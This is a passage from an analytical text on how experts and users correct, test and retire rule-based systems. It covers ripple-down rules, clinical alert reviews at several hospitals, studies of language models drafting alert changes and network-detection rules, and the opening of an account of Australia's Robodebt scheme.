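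Pathologists probably aren't unusual in giving different answers in different contexts. The food-rescue employee did too, writing a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods but favouring short trips when she chose between pairs. If Compton and Jansen are right, a panel will write worse rules when asked to state the right savings rule in general than when shown a refused claim and asked what makes that claim different.

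### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, does the latter. Each rule keeps a copy of the case that led someone to write it, and every correction is an exception to one particular rule. The original version works like this:

1. The program runs a new case through the rules. If a rule's conditions hold, the program provisionally accepts its conclusion and then tries that rule's exceptions. If the conditions don't hold, it tries the next rule at the same level.
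2. The expert accepts or rejects the final conclusion.
3. If she rejects it, the program shows her the stored case behind the rule that gave the wrong conclusion, next to the new case.
4. She picks at least one condition that is true of the new case and false of the stored one, and enters the right conclusion.
5. The program adds this as an exception to the rule that went wrong, after any exceptions already there. If no rule had applied, it adds a new rule at the end of the top level.
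6. The program stores the new case with the new rule.

Three invented patients show the method at work. Free T4 is one of the thyroid's own hormones, and levothyroxine is a replacement for it.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TSH** (normal: 0.4 to 4) | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| **Free T4** (normal: 10 to 20) | 7 | 14 | 13 |
| **Takes levothyroxine** | No | For three years | For two weeks |
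| **Program's comment** | None | Thyroid probably underactive | Dose may be too low |
| **Pathologist's comment** | Thyroid probably underactive | Dose may be too low | Too early to judge the dose |
| **Condition she adds** | TSH is above 4 | Takes levothyroxine | Treatment began less than six weeks ago |

The program has no rules when case A arrives, so it makes no comment, and the pathologist writes the first rule. Case B also has a high TSH, so the program calls the thyroid underactive. She rejects this. The program shows her case A, and she sees that only patient B takes levothyroxine. When case C arrives, the program applies the first rule and then its exception, and comments on the dose. The pathologist rejects that as well, because TSH takes weeks to settle after treatment begins. This time the program shows her case B, and the difference is how long each patient has been on treatment.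 The rules now read:

> IF TSH is above 4, THEN "thyroid probably underactive",
>
> EXCEPT IF the patient takes levothyroxine, THEN "dose may be too low",
>
> EXCEPT IF treatment began less than six weeks ago, THEN "too early to judge the dose".

The pathologist did not have to look at case A again while correcting case C, and this holds in general. Each stored case gets its conclusion from the rule written for it, and a new exception can change only the cases that get their conclusion from the rule it corrects. Exactly one stored case does, and the program has just shown it to the expert and made her exclude it from the exception. One comparison therefore protects all the stored cases, however many there are.

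Cases that nobody stored have no such protection. When correcting case B, the pathologist could have picked "free T4 is normal", which separates B from A just as well, and the program would have accepted it. The next untreated patient with a high TSH and a normal free T4 would have received a comment about the dose of a medicine she doesn't take. The method guarantees that a correction doesn't change the comments on stored cases, but making a sensible correction depends on the expert's knowledge.

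### Results from pathology

The developers of GARVAN-ES1 rebuilt it with about 550 simpler rules, using ripple-down rules, and reported that they could add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because they were rebuilding a system whose contents they already knew, while the original rate included the time spent finding out what the rules should be.

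Later use is better evidence. The company Beamtree sells such systems to medical laboratories, and about 1,000 separate sets of rules appear to be in use around the world. The laboratories' chemical pathologists wrote the rules themselves, without a programmer. Adding a rule takes at most a few minutes, even when a system already has thousands.

This shows that people with no programming training can maintain a large rule-based system for a long time, but not that taking part makes them trust it more. Continued use is a sign of reliance, and laboratories that disliked the software presumably stopped paying for it and so weren't counted.

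Laboratories also suit the method unusually well. In *Ripple down rules*, Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992) note that the most successful medical expert systems seem to be those that interpret laboratory data. Each case arrives as a short list of numbers, and the program's comments are only advice to another doctor. By contrast, a caseworker at the heating agency who could add an exception within minutes would be changing who receives public money, and two caseworkers who disagreed about insurance payments could keep writing exceptions to each other's exceptions.

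Another limit of the method is that the original version gives each case only one conclusion, which is awkward for a patient with two diseases. A later version allows several, but a new rule may then affect many stored cases, and the program has to check them all. In practice, the expert sees two or three of these cases before she has excluded the rest. The same knowledge may also have to go into several branches, because an exception applies only in the branch where someone added it.

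Corrections also depend on somebody noticing the error, which is least likely for rare cases. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* suggests that the program should warn the expert whenever a case differs from those it has seen before, so that nobody has to write rules in advance for situations that may never occur. The researchers tested this with simulated experts, programs that supply the corrections a person would otherwise make. This let them run many cases, but it couldn't show whether people would tire of the warnings.

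### Editing a shared list and testing it

Most organisations keep their rules in a shared list and edit them directly. They can still protect old cases with regression tests, each of which is a stored case with its correct result. After each edit, the maintainers run all the stored cases and look at every result that differs from the correct one.

Regression tests on a large archive are better than a ripple-down system at catching a condition that is too broad. If the heating agency had tested its insurance amendment on last year's 50,000 claims before using it, it might have found 400 changed decisions, only six of them after a fire. The man with the stolen bicycle would have been among the 400. A ripple-down system would have shown the caseworker a single stored case, perhaps a claimant with high savings and no insurance payment. The condition "received an insurance payment" would have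 distinguished that case from the new one, so the comparison would not have shown that the condition was too broad.

Tests are less useful for deciding what to write. A failed test shows that a result has changed, but the maintainer must then work out which of several interacting rules caused the change. With ripple-down rules, the person who spots the error already sees the rule responsible and a case that explains it.

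The two methods also differ in how they handle new laws. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) points out that legislators amend and repeal laws at irregular and unpredictable intervals, and that this has limited the practical use of software built on those laws. When parliament raises the income limit to €1,500, the agency can change one number in a shared list and keep the old limit for old claims. In a ripple-down system, the old limit may appear in several branches, and if the agency corrected it one refused claimant at a time, it would wrongly refuse many people before fixing every branch.

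New laws also make stored cases out of date. After the increase, a test with a refusal at €1,450 as its expected result will fail because the program correctly applies the new law. For each changed result, someone has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong. Caseworkers and claimants could help, since the decision requires no programming. The agency could show a panel twenty claims whose outcomes would change under a draft amendment and ask whether each change is fair.

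The methods can also be combined. A caseworker could propose an exception by comparing two claims, as a pathologist compares two cases, and the agency could test the exception on last year's claims before adopting it. An override would then start a review of the rule.

### Suggestions from software at Vanderbilt

People have so far written every correction, but software can now propose corrections for people to approve or reject. Two studies at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried early versions of this approach with the hospital's rule-based alerts.

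In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) described seven alerts to ChatGPT and asked which exclusions or medicines to add. Four physicians and a pharmacist then rated its 36 suggestions and 29 that clinicians had made earlier, without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged 2.7 for usefulness and 1.8 for acceptability without edits, compared with 3.5 and 2.8 for the clinicians' suggestions. Still, nine of the twenty best-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT, though one of those nine included a medicine that doesn't exist.

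ChatGPT's suggestions were on average more than twice as long as the clinicians', so the reviewers may have guessed where they came from. The model is also long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence of what current software can do. The score of 2.8 for the clinicians' own suggestions remains more relevant. Reviewers hesitated to accept even a colleague's idea unchanged, so most suggestions need more work before they can become rules.

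Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, derived suggestions for changing alerts from the hospital's records instead of a language model. They trained a model on nearly three million alerts from 2019 and 2020 to predict when staff would accept an alert, then extracted IF-THEN patterns for situations in which staff rarely did. For example, if staff almost never accepted a breast cancer screening alert for patients in hospice care, the suggestion was to stop showing it for those patients.

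The process produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that staff had already made, and clinicians judged another 20 to be correct. Together, these 96 would have prevented 9.3% of the alerts. Staff made one of the matching changes in March 2023, more than two years after the data ended, so the software might have found it much sooner.

The rejected suggestions show more about what human approval adds. Reviewers knew things that the data did not contain, and they could reject a suggestion on that basis. The records show which alerts staff ignored, but not whether staff were right to ignore them. One suggestion would have switched off a reminder to record children's weight at a hospital where staff seldom responded to it. A clinician said that low acceptance there would point to a need for staff training. Another would have stopped an urgent alert about suicide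 risk for staff from one behavioural health department, and clinicians replied that a provider's department does not affect whether the alert is appropriate. Because of a state law, the hospital also kept an alert about overdose risk in a situation where its committee had mixed opinions.

### Ten experts and a machine's security rules

*Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test, using rules that detect attacks on computer networks. Such a rule might raise an alert if traffic to a certain port contains a certain sequence of bytes. The researchers reviewed eleven earlier projects that used language models to write these rules and found that ten had no way for people to give feedback.

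In one study, researchers gave 27 language models descriptions of networks and their known weaknesses, in some cases with sample attack code. The models produced 2,871 drafts that looked like rules for Snort, a widely used detection program, and Snort could read 1,863 of them. For the best large models, that share reached 85 to 87% in one of the test networks. More than half of the valid rules needed at least one round of automatic correction, in which a syntax checker sent the error back to the model.

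A valid rule can still detect nothing useful. The paper's abstract reports logic errors in 12% of cases, based on an automatic check for two simple faults: network addresses that weren't in the description, and references to unrelated weaknesses. Together, these faults affected 2.8% of drafts when the model had no attack code and 12.9% when it did. The check couldn't detect faulty reasoning, so the share of rules with logic errors may be much higher.

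The researchers invited 137 experts to judge drafts by one of the best models, and ten completed the study. Each saw four rules, after the researchers had filtered out the simple faults. The experts accepted the rules in 37.5% of their judgements. (Elsewhere the paper says that more than 70% of the time they declined to deploy a rule without changes, which doesn't quite match that figure.) One expert noticed that a rule monitored the wrong port. Another found that a rule detected one kind of traffic while its message warned about another. Many complained that the rules were general enough to raise constant false alarms.

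Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that experience is critical for spotting faults, but their data barely support this. The four participants with at least three years' experience rejected the rule in 11 of 16 judgements, which implies that the other six did so in about 14 of 24. The gap would have closed if two answers had been different. Nobody tested the four rules on recorded attacks, so some rejections may have been mistakes.

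The drafting system scored 67 out of 100 for usability, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 74. This is borderline, since the researchers count scores above 67 as good. Participants could try some functions freely, but the large models were slow, so they saw prepared examples of generating and modifying complex rules. They were therefore partly rating a demonstration.

The study's participants rated their trust in the system to deploy its own rules at an average of 2.0 out of 5. The paper reports an average of 4.3 for the need to keep a person involved and calls this nearly unanimous, but the answers in its appendix average 3.2, with six of the ten participants choosing the middle of the scale. The researchers didn't ask how much participants would trust the rules once an expert had approved them, so the study can't show how much trust the approval step adds.

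The experts saw drafts written by DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model from early 2025. A stronger model might well write rules that more experts would accept. Better drafts would also make it harder to judge what approval contributes, because the remaining errors would be harder to see.

### Is approving a rule the same as writing it?

An agency could let software draft amendments to its rules, have the claimants' panel approve them, and still say that claimants maintain the rules. Whether that description is fair depends on what the panel loses by not writing the amendments itself.

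When people approve drafted rules instead of writing their own, the first thing they lose may be knowledge. A pathologist who has to separate case B from case A works out why the old rule failed, a step that someone approving a finished exception can skip. One of Di Filippo and colleagues' more experienced participants said that an engineer would have to research a weakness "from the ground up" before starting to fix the draft. On average, participants rated the effort of correcting rejected rules 4.25 out of 5, yet they rated modifying the model's rules in general as fairly easy. The hard part of changing a port number is knowing which number is right. If approving a rule properly takes the same research as writing one, drafts save less time than they seem to, and people who do save the time may be skipping the research.

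People can still contribute knowledge when their role is to approve or reject suggestions. The Vanderbilt clinicians rejected the suicide-risk suggestion because they knew what the alert was for. But they were answering questions about alerts they knew from their own work. A claimant who reads a draft clause about insurance payments may not know which households it affects.

An approver also has less control than an author, because she can block a bad rule but can't get a good one that nobody drafts. The 2024 method at Vanderbilt could only propose situations in which to stop showing an alert, not new alerts for patients whom the existing rules missed. Similarly, if the agency's software learns from past overrides, it may propose an exception for fire victims whom caseworkers have helped, but nothing for pensioners who gave up on the form. People may not mind this limited control as much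 as they should, since being able to adjust results slightly was enough to win over many participants in the forecasting experiments.

If ownership comes from effort, as the experiments with storage boxes and origami suggest, the drafting tool should weaken it too. One security expert said the tool would make the work "less fun" because it would automate most of the thinking. But that is one remark, and neither the Vanderbilt studies nor Di Filippo and colleagues measured attachment to a rule. Less attachment could even be useful, since people may find faults more easily in a draft that isn't theirs.

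Responsibility, however, does not seem to shrink along with the rest. Most participants blamed the human reviewer when asked who is at fault if an expert accepts a machine's rule and it then misses an attack. One added that the system might change how reviewers approach detection over time, which could lead them to approve drafts by habit. A panel member who did this would be answerable for a rule she didn't write and didn't fully understand.

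None of these studies compared people who approved drafts with people who wrote rules for the same problem. The heating agency could make that comparison fairly cheaply by giving caseworkers the same ten wrong refusals and asking half to write an amendment for each, and the other half to approve or reject a machine's draft. Running both sets of amendments on last year's claims would show which caused fewer new errors. Asking everyone to predict the decisions on unfamiliar claims would show who had understood the rules, and a survey could compare how far each group trusted them.

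Until someone has done this, the agency can at least make approval more like the pathologist's task. Along with the text of a draft rule, it could show the panel the fire victim's claim next to the claim of the man with the stolen bicycle, and the decision each would get under the new rule. Di Filippo and colleagues' participants seem to have wanted something similar. The features they valued most included a tool that found sample attacks and one that tested rules, and one participant asked for a way to measure how well a draft rule performed on recorded attacks.

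## Finding and retiring rules that go wrong

Somebody has to notice that a rule is failing before anyone can draft or approve a repair. Hospitals are a good place to study how people do this because their record systems log each warning and how the doctor or nurse responded.

### What happens when an alert fires

In 2019 UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, tested an alert for patients whose hearts pump weakly. Doctors measure this by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves it with each beat. When it is low, guidelines recommend one of three drugs called beta-blockers. Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, describe a rule that works roughly like this:

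> WHEN a clinician opens a patient's chart during an office visit, IF the patient is 18 or older AND the ejection fraction is 40% or less AND the patient takes none of the three drugs AND has no recorded allergy to them, THEN show a message with an option to prescribe one.

Opening the chart triggers the alert if all the conditions hold. This alert is interruptive, meaning the clinician has to respond before continuing. Passive alerts only appear somewhere in the record, and some rules run without showing anything.

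The clinician can order the drug or override the alert by closing it without ordering, often after picking a reason from a list. An override doesn't always mean she disagrees. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again.

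Too many alerts cause alert fatigue. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines this as the mental state that results when alerts take up too much time and energy, which can lead clinicians to ignore relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. When this happens, trust has lost what Lee and See call specificity. A nurse who has closed forty useless alerts may close the next one without reading it, so bad rules can make an unchanged good rule useless.

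### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small team of clinicians and analysts searched for bad alerts at the Mayo Clinic. They began with an inventory and found that about 3,125 alert rules fired 51 million times in the clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023. More than 90% of those firings were passive or invisible. About 1,500 of the rules were interruptive, and they fired 3.7 million times.

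The team then ranked the interruptive alerts by how often staff overrode them, leaving out warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

Next, the team showed the ranking to a standing panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff. It asked them why each alert existed, why people overrode it and whether it needed more work. These are four of the panel's answers:

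| Alert | Firings in six months | Override rate | Panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home medicines not verified at admission** | 303,166 | 99% | It fires if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it |
| **Suicidal thoughts, for nurses** | 141,431 | 98% | It uses diagnoses on the patient's long-term problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission |
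| **Early screening for discharge** | 120,552 | 86% | Regulations require it |
| **Allergies not verified** | 101,397 | 98% | It fires if a doctor gets there before the nurse or pharmacist |

A doctor may be right to override the medicines alert every time, because the task it describes is still on the pharmacist's list. The discharge alert is harder to deal with. The panel traced four of the eight alerts with steady override rates to regulatory requirements, so it could explain those alerts but not simply switch them off.

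Ranking rules by overrides makes review manageable, since a panel can discuss eleven rules in one meeting but not 1,500. However, it can't reveal a rule that fails to produce a warning when it should, because nobody can override a message that never appears. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving the way a drug enters the body, including both missing and needless alerts. Finding a missing alert takes someone who knows which patients should have triggered it.

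### A rule that failed without changing

Three of Mayo's eleven alerts had suddenly become much more common. One warns staff that a patient with an infection isn't under the right isolation precautions. Overrides of that alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost a tenth of all overrides.

The expert panel wasn't familiar with this alert, so the team set up two focus groups. The technical group found no errors in the rule's logic and no recent changes to it. The other group, which included operational managers and clinical staff from the affected site, found several causes outside the software. Around the time of the rise, Mayo had stopped requiring masks against COVID-19 except around high-risk patients. The alert was also reaching the wrong people. Its designers had meant it for infection-control administrators, but someone had later changed it to interrupt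 nurses and doctors. Bedside nurses at the site felt that checking isolation wasn't their job, and many of them were new.

Al Wahsh and colleagues don't explain exactly how the new masking policy led to more overrides. Perhaps universal masking had covered precautions that staff now had to arrange for each patient. The timing fits, but staff turnover at the site may also have contributed. Rereading the rule wouldn't have revealed the problem, just as rereading the heating rule wouldn't reveal the tax office's switch to gross income.

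The team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting them. According to the paper, the approach improved the hospital's alerts overall, but the paper gives no override rates from after the redesign and doesn't measure trust. So it is better evidence about how to find a fault than about whether the redesign worked.

### Clickbusters at Vanderbilt

Before researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tried software that suggests changes to alerts, the hospital asked its own clinicians for them. In 2020 it ran two three-month rounds of a programme called Clickbusters, in which volunteers chose alerts to review. McCoy, Russo and colleagues, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, set out ten steps for each review:

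1. Read the alert's conditions and see when it fires.
2. Look up how often it fires and how often staff accept it.
3. Trace its history, including who built it and why.
4. See it as a user does, by sampling cases, reading override comments and writing personally to the people who receive it most.
5. Check the medical evidence behind it.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all and, if so, how to improve it.
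7. Discuss the proposed change with clinical and technical leaders.
8. Make the change in a development copy of the system.
9. Test the alert and release it.
10. Measure what happened and share the results.

The hospital started with 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Only 42,982 of those were interruptive. Over the two rounds, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off ten. McCoy and colleagues estimate that this removed 71,227 firings a week. They report a reduction of 15.43%, which is the sum of separate percentages for the two rounds. Measured against the initial weekly firings, the reduction is 14.6%.

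More than half of that reduction came from removing a single alert about chronic care management, which had fired 40,813 times a week. The volunteer who removed it was a primary care doctor without the hospital's certificate in customising the record system. It probably took a clinician to decide that nobody needed the alert, but not to find it, since a list sorted by number of firings would have put it near the top.

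The estimate for the modified alerts is probably too high. To account for the pandemic and other outside changes, McCoy and colleagues compared the reviewed alerts with alerts that nobody had modified. In their illustration, if the unmodified alerts fired 20% less often, they counted 80% of any fall in the modified ones. But if a modified alert went from 100 firings to 80 for the same outside reasons, this method would attribute 16 fewer firings to the volunteer's change, when the right number is zero. The method is correct for alerts that someone turned off, so most of the total reduction stands.

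Doctors and nurses may also have noticed less relief than the total suggests, because many of the 71,227 firings that disappeared must have been passive messages. A news article by Vanderbilt University Medical Center says that all of them were interruptive, which can't be right because there were only 42,982 interruptive firings a week to begin with.

The programme turned the work into a game with points, a leader board and a golden mouse trophy. Volunteers earned up to 4 points for analysing an alert, 2 for designing a change, 4 for building it and 5 for evaluating it. The organisers multiplied these points by a score for how burdensome and complex the alert was. With a multiplier of 18, a volunteer would get 72 points for analysis alone, but 270 for also designing, building and evaluating a change. Volunteers therefore had a reason to change alerts that were fine, but they left 32 of the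 84 unchanged, so the incentive can't have overwhelmed their judgement.

McCoy and colleagues counted how often alerts fired but didn't measure trust. They reported that the programme left the hospital with a group of users who were more interested in the alerts and knew more about them, but they give no survey results to support this. They also report that staff accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of interruptive ones before the programme, but they don't give the same figures for afterwards. A rise in acceptance would have been some evidence that staff relied more on the alerts that remained. They also don't say whether any patient missed a useful warning, which matters because turning off every alert would also cut firings, to zero.

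### Clinicians on the committees, but few retirements

For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people about alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between September 2023 and March 2024. Fifteen were clinicians who receive alerts, four sat on committees that decide on requests for new ones, two were doctors who help design them, and one worked in information systems.

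Clinicians already took part in running this system. The four committee members were pharmacists and nurses, and both design doctors also treated patients in the hospital. Yet the doctors and other clinicians who received the alerts found many of them unhelpful. One said of the alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." These clinicians were willing to put up with false alarms about serious dangers, so they weren't simply asking for fewer alerts. But the number of false alarms had made them lose trust in the alerts, and Khan and Schnipper report that clinicians ended up overriding most alerts, whether or not the warning was appropriate.

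The distrust was mutual. One committee member said it was very frustrating that counterparts pushed for interruptive alerts because "we don't trust the [end-user] to do the right thing". Each side's distrust can increase the other's. A committee that expects doctors to miss things adds alerts, the doctors start ignoring alerts, and the committee then sees more evidence that doctors miss things.

The two sides also disagreed about what makes an alert good. The informant from information systems thought an alert was "really good" if users accepted it even 20% of the time. That is reasonable when comparing alerts with each other, since Vanderbilt's staff had accepted only 9.1% of interruptive alerts. But a doctor who receives such an alert closes four messages for every one she uses.

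The hospital retired between zero and two of its thousands of alerts each month. The information systems team looked monthly at alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1% or less, and took some of them back to the committees that had approved them, but those committees were often reluctant to retire them. Even at two a month, retiring a thousand alerts would take more than forty years. The threshold also leaves many poor rules in place, since the team would usually not review an alert that staff accept 2% of the time.

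Part of the reluctance may be the ownership effect, but blame probably matters more. If a committee retires an alert and a patient then comes to harm, people will ask why it did so, but nobody holds it responsible for the time doctors lose to useless alerts. The hospital involved users when it developed alerts but hardly at all when it decided whether to keep them, and one of the design doctors said it had not invested in talking to users over an alert's whole life.

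These findings come from a small and unusual group of fifteen clinicians. The researchers emailed about 444 clinicians and got four volunteers, and participants suggested the other eleven. Khan and Schnipper acknowledge that people with strong feelings about alerts may have been more likely to reply. Nine of the fifteen were junior doctors talking to a senior one, which may have affected what they said. The study can show that these problems exist at the hospital but not how common they are. The low response also suggests that mass email may be a poor way to recruit busy staff.

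### Testing rules in silence

Informants at the Brigham spoke well of silent testing, in which a new alert runs on real patients' records but shows nothing to the staff. The hospital collects data for a few weeks, sometimes up to a month, to see how often the alert would fire and whether it would be right. The committee can then fix or drop a bad alert before it interrupts anyone.

Unlike a test on stored cases, silent mode runs a rule on the data that the system receives now. If a laboratory changed its units last week, a silent test could reveal the problem, while a test on last year's cases would not. But a silent test can't show what a doctor would do with the message. It also wouldn't have caught the fault in Mayo's isolation alert, because that fault appeared only after the hospital changed its masking policy.

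Hospitals could use the same method to retire rules. They could switch an alert to silent mode for a month before deciding whether to delete it, and check what happened to the patients it would have flagged. If doctors gave those patients the right treatment anyway, the committee would have a better reason to retire the alert than a low acceptance rate. Clickbusters similarly recommends trying the change for a short time or with a small group of users while staff watch for unexpected effects. None of the three hospitals reports how many bad rules such tests stopped.

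### A heart-failure alert that clinicians helped to design

The Colorado trial is the only randomised comparison among these studies. The researchers randomly assigned 28 primary care clinics to either the redesigned heart-failure alert or a commercial one from the supplier of the record system.

Trinkley, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating the Practical Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model With Best Practices*, describe how clinicians took part in the redesign, which began with focus groups. Most clinicians said in the discussion that they strongly disliked interruptive alerts. When each then drew an ideal alert on paper, many drew an interruptive one, and the team made the alert interruptive. In separate focus groups, patients discussed what mattered to them in heart-failure treatment.

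The team emailed draft screens to clinicians and asked specific questions about them. It then watched clinicians use the alert on simulated patients while thinking aloud. These tests showed that many clinicians wrongly believed that lung disease rules out beta-blockers, so the team added a line to correct this. Clinicians also repeatedly asked for a full list of the patient's medicines, but the team left it out because it would have made the message too crowded.

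After the launch, a clinician reported an error in how the team had built an alert, and the team corrected it. (The 2020 paper places the error in the redesigned alert, while the trial report places it in the commercial one.)

Clinicians "adopted" the redesigned alert in 66 of 106 firings (62%), compared with 17 of 59 (29%) for the commercial alert. They prescribed a recommended drug after 15 firings of the redesigned alert (14%) and after none of the commercial alert's firings. The health system kept the redesigned alert in all 28 clinics.

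But the alerts differed in many ways besides who had helped to design them:

| | Redesigned alert | Commercial alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients it looks for** | Those with a diagnosis that states a low ejection fraction, or a scan that shows one | Those with a heart-failure diagnosis and a scan that shows a low ejection fraction |
| **Lists of drugs and allergies** | Customised to the health system | The supplier's, with gaps |
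| **Facts shown** | Ejection fraction, recent blood pressure and heart rate, benefits and cautions | Ejection fraction |
| **Action offered** | Prepare an order for a starting dose without leaving the message | Open another screen with many drugs, tests and follow-up visits |
| **Easiest way to close it** | Press "accept", which prepares an order | Press "dismiss" |

The last row makes the main result harder to interpret. Trinkley and colleagues counted an alert as adopted if the clinician did something other than dismiss it outright, and the redesigned alert had no dismiss button. The missing button may therefore explain some of the gap between 62% and 29%.

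The prescriptions are stronger evidence because the researchers checked them against patients' charts. But the easiest way for a clinician in a hurry to dismiss the message was to prepare an order. Two clinicians ordered the drug by accident. Neither patient picked it up, and the researchers excluded both orders from the results.

The trial was also small. The researchers had planned for 784 subjects, but the alerts fired for only 83 patients. The researchers stopped the trial early because the commercial alert had led to no prescriptions, and they dropped a planned analysis that would have accounted for similarities between patients at the same clinic. The difference in prescribing is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

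It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' participation. Trinkley and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the design decisions didn't need local input. For instance, any competent designer would know that a doctor wants to see the heart rate before prescribing a drug that slows the heart. A comparison with a third alert, designed by experts without focus groups or user tests, would have shown what the clinicians added. The food-rescue study also lacked such a comparison.

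The commercial alert also had faults that counting overrides would not have revealed. It did not fire for patients with an allergy to beta-agonists, a different group of drugs that includes some asthma inhalers. It also counted some patients as already taking the right drug when they were taking a version that the guidelines don't recommend. A pharmacist could have found both problems by reading the supplier's lists, without a focus group.

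The trial did not measure trust but, unusually, it tested a system largely on people who presumably hadn't helped design it. In later interviews, only six of the fifteen clinicians who had received the redesigned alert remembered it, so knowing that colleagues had worked on it is unlikely to explain why people followed it more often. If participation helped, it was probably by improving the message.

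### Which steps changed the rules

The clearest improvements came when someone who understood the work also had a practical way to get a rule changed. In Clickbusters, each volunteer considered whether one alert or a group of related alerts should exist, and had a way to get them changed. The leaders still had to approve the changes but usually did so quickly, and ten alerts were removed in two short rounds. The Brigham also collected acceptance rates and discussed them every month, but it sent each doubtful alert back to the people who had wanted it. These reviews seem to have added meetings but changed little for most of the hospital's old alerts.

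Mayo's expert panel falls somewhere in between. In one session it explained why staff overrode the worst alerts, which must have saved the analysts a lot of work. But Al Wahsh and colleagues report no repairs to the eight alerts with steady override rates. They followed only one alert through to a redesign. The panel didn't know that alert, and a focus group with people from the affected site found out what was wrong with it.

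User testing in Colorado also led to specific changes, such as the line about lung disease. The trial can't show how much that line contributed, but the team learned something new and acted on it. Meetings with leaders didn't improve the rule, but the clinics wouldn't have used it without them. Early approval for the alert lapsed when the health system took over several practices and its priorities changed, so the team had to ask each practice again.

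The heating agency could copy much of this. It could rank its rules by how many refusals caseworkers overturn, ask the caseworkers who see those refusals what is going wrong, and let someone other than a rule's author decide whether to keep the rule. It would also need to sample refusals that nobody overturned, since the ranking misses claimants who give up.

However, retiring a benefit rule has larger consequences than retiring an alert. When a hospital turns off an alert, the doctor still decides what to prescribe. If the agency turns off the savings condition, the program starts paying everyone excluded by that condition alone, which the agency may have no legal power to do. The agency could first run the rules without the condition in the background for a month, while still paying claims under the old ones. The panel would then see which households would gain and what the change would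 cost before anyone received or lost €60.

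## Giving participants authority, time and information

A panel that can see which households would gain from dropping the savings condition may still be unable to change anything. Its members may not understand the figures, may have had one evening to read them, or may learn at the meeting that the director has already decided. A person who is supposed to correct a rule needs five things:

| Condition | On the heating panel | Sign that it is missing |
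|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Members can read the savings condition and see whom it refused | They only get a summary by the rule's author |
| **Competence** | Members know gross income from net, or have an adviser who does | Every vote follows the official's recommendation |
| **Time** | The agency pays members for days spent reading cases | Papers arrive the night before |
| **Power** | A vote against a draft stops it | The agency thanks the panel and releases the draft unchanged |
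| **Protection** | A caseworker can call a rule unlawful without risking her job | Only people who are about to retire object |

Participants need authority, time and information, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. In Australia, an experienced government employee with access to the files saw that a rule was creating false debts. She reported this in writing but didn't have the authority to stop it.

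### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. The overview of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method.

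The department obtained each person's earnings from the tax office, often as a single figure for the whole year. If that figure didn't match what the person had declared, the system required her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the figure, the system divided the earnings evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit she had received.

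Suppose a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and gets a $500 benefit in each. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Under the invented benefit rules, every dollar a person earns above $200 in a fortnight reduces that fortnight's benefit by 50 cents.

- Her earnings for the year are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000.
- The system divides this by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight.
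- That is $800 over the limit, so it concludes that each benefit payment was $400 too high.
- Over 13 fortnights, it claims back 13 × $400 = $5,200. A 10% penalty, which the scheme could add, brings this to $5,720.

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so they got help when they had no income. According to an article in Austaxpolicy, averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

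Before Robodebt, the department used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. A mismatch with tax data prompted a compliance officer to read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments and was supposed to handle most of them without staff. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

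Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that most cases would depend on averaging. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

### Five years of warnings

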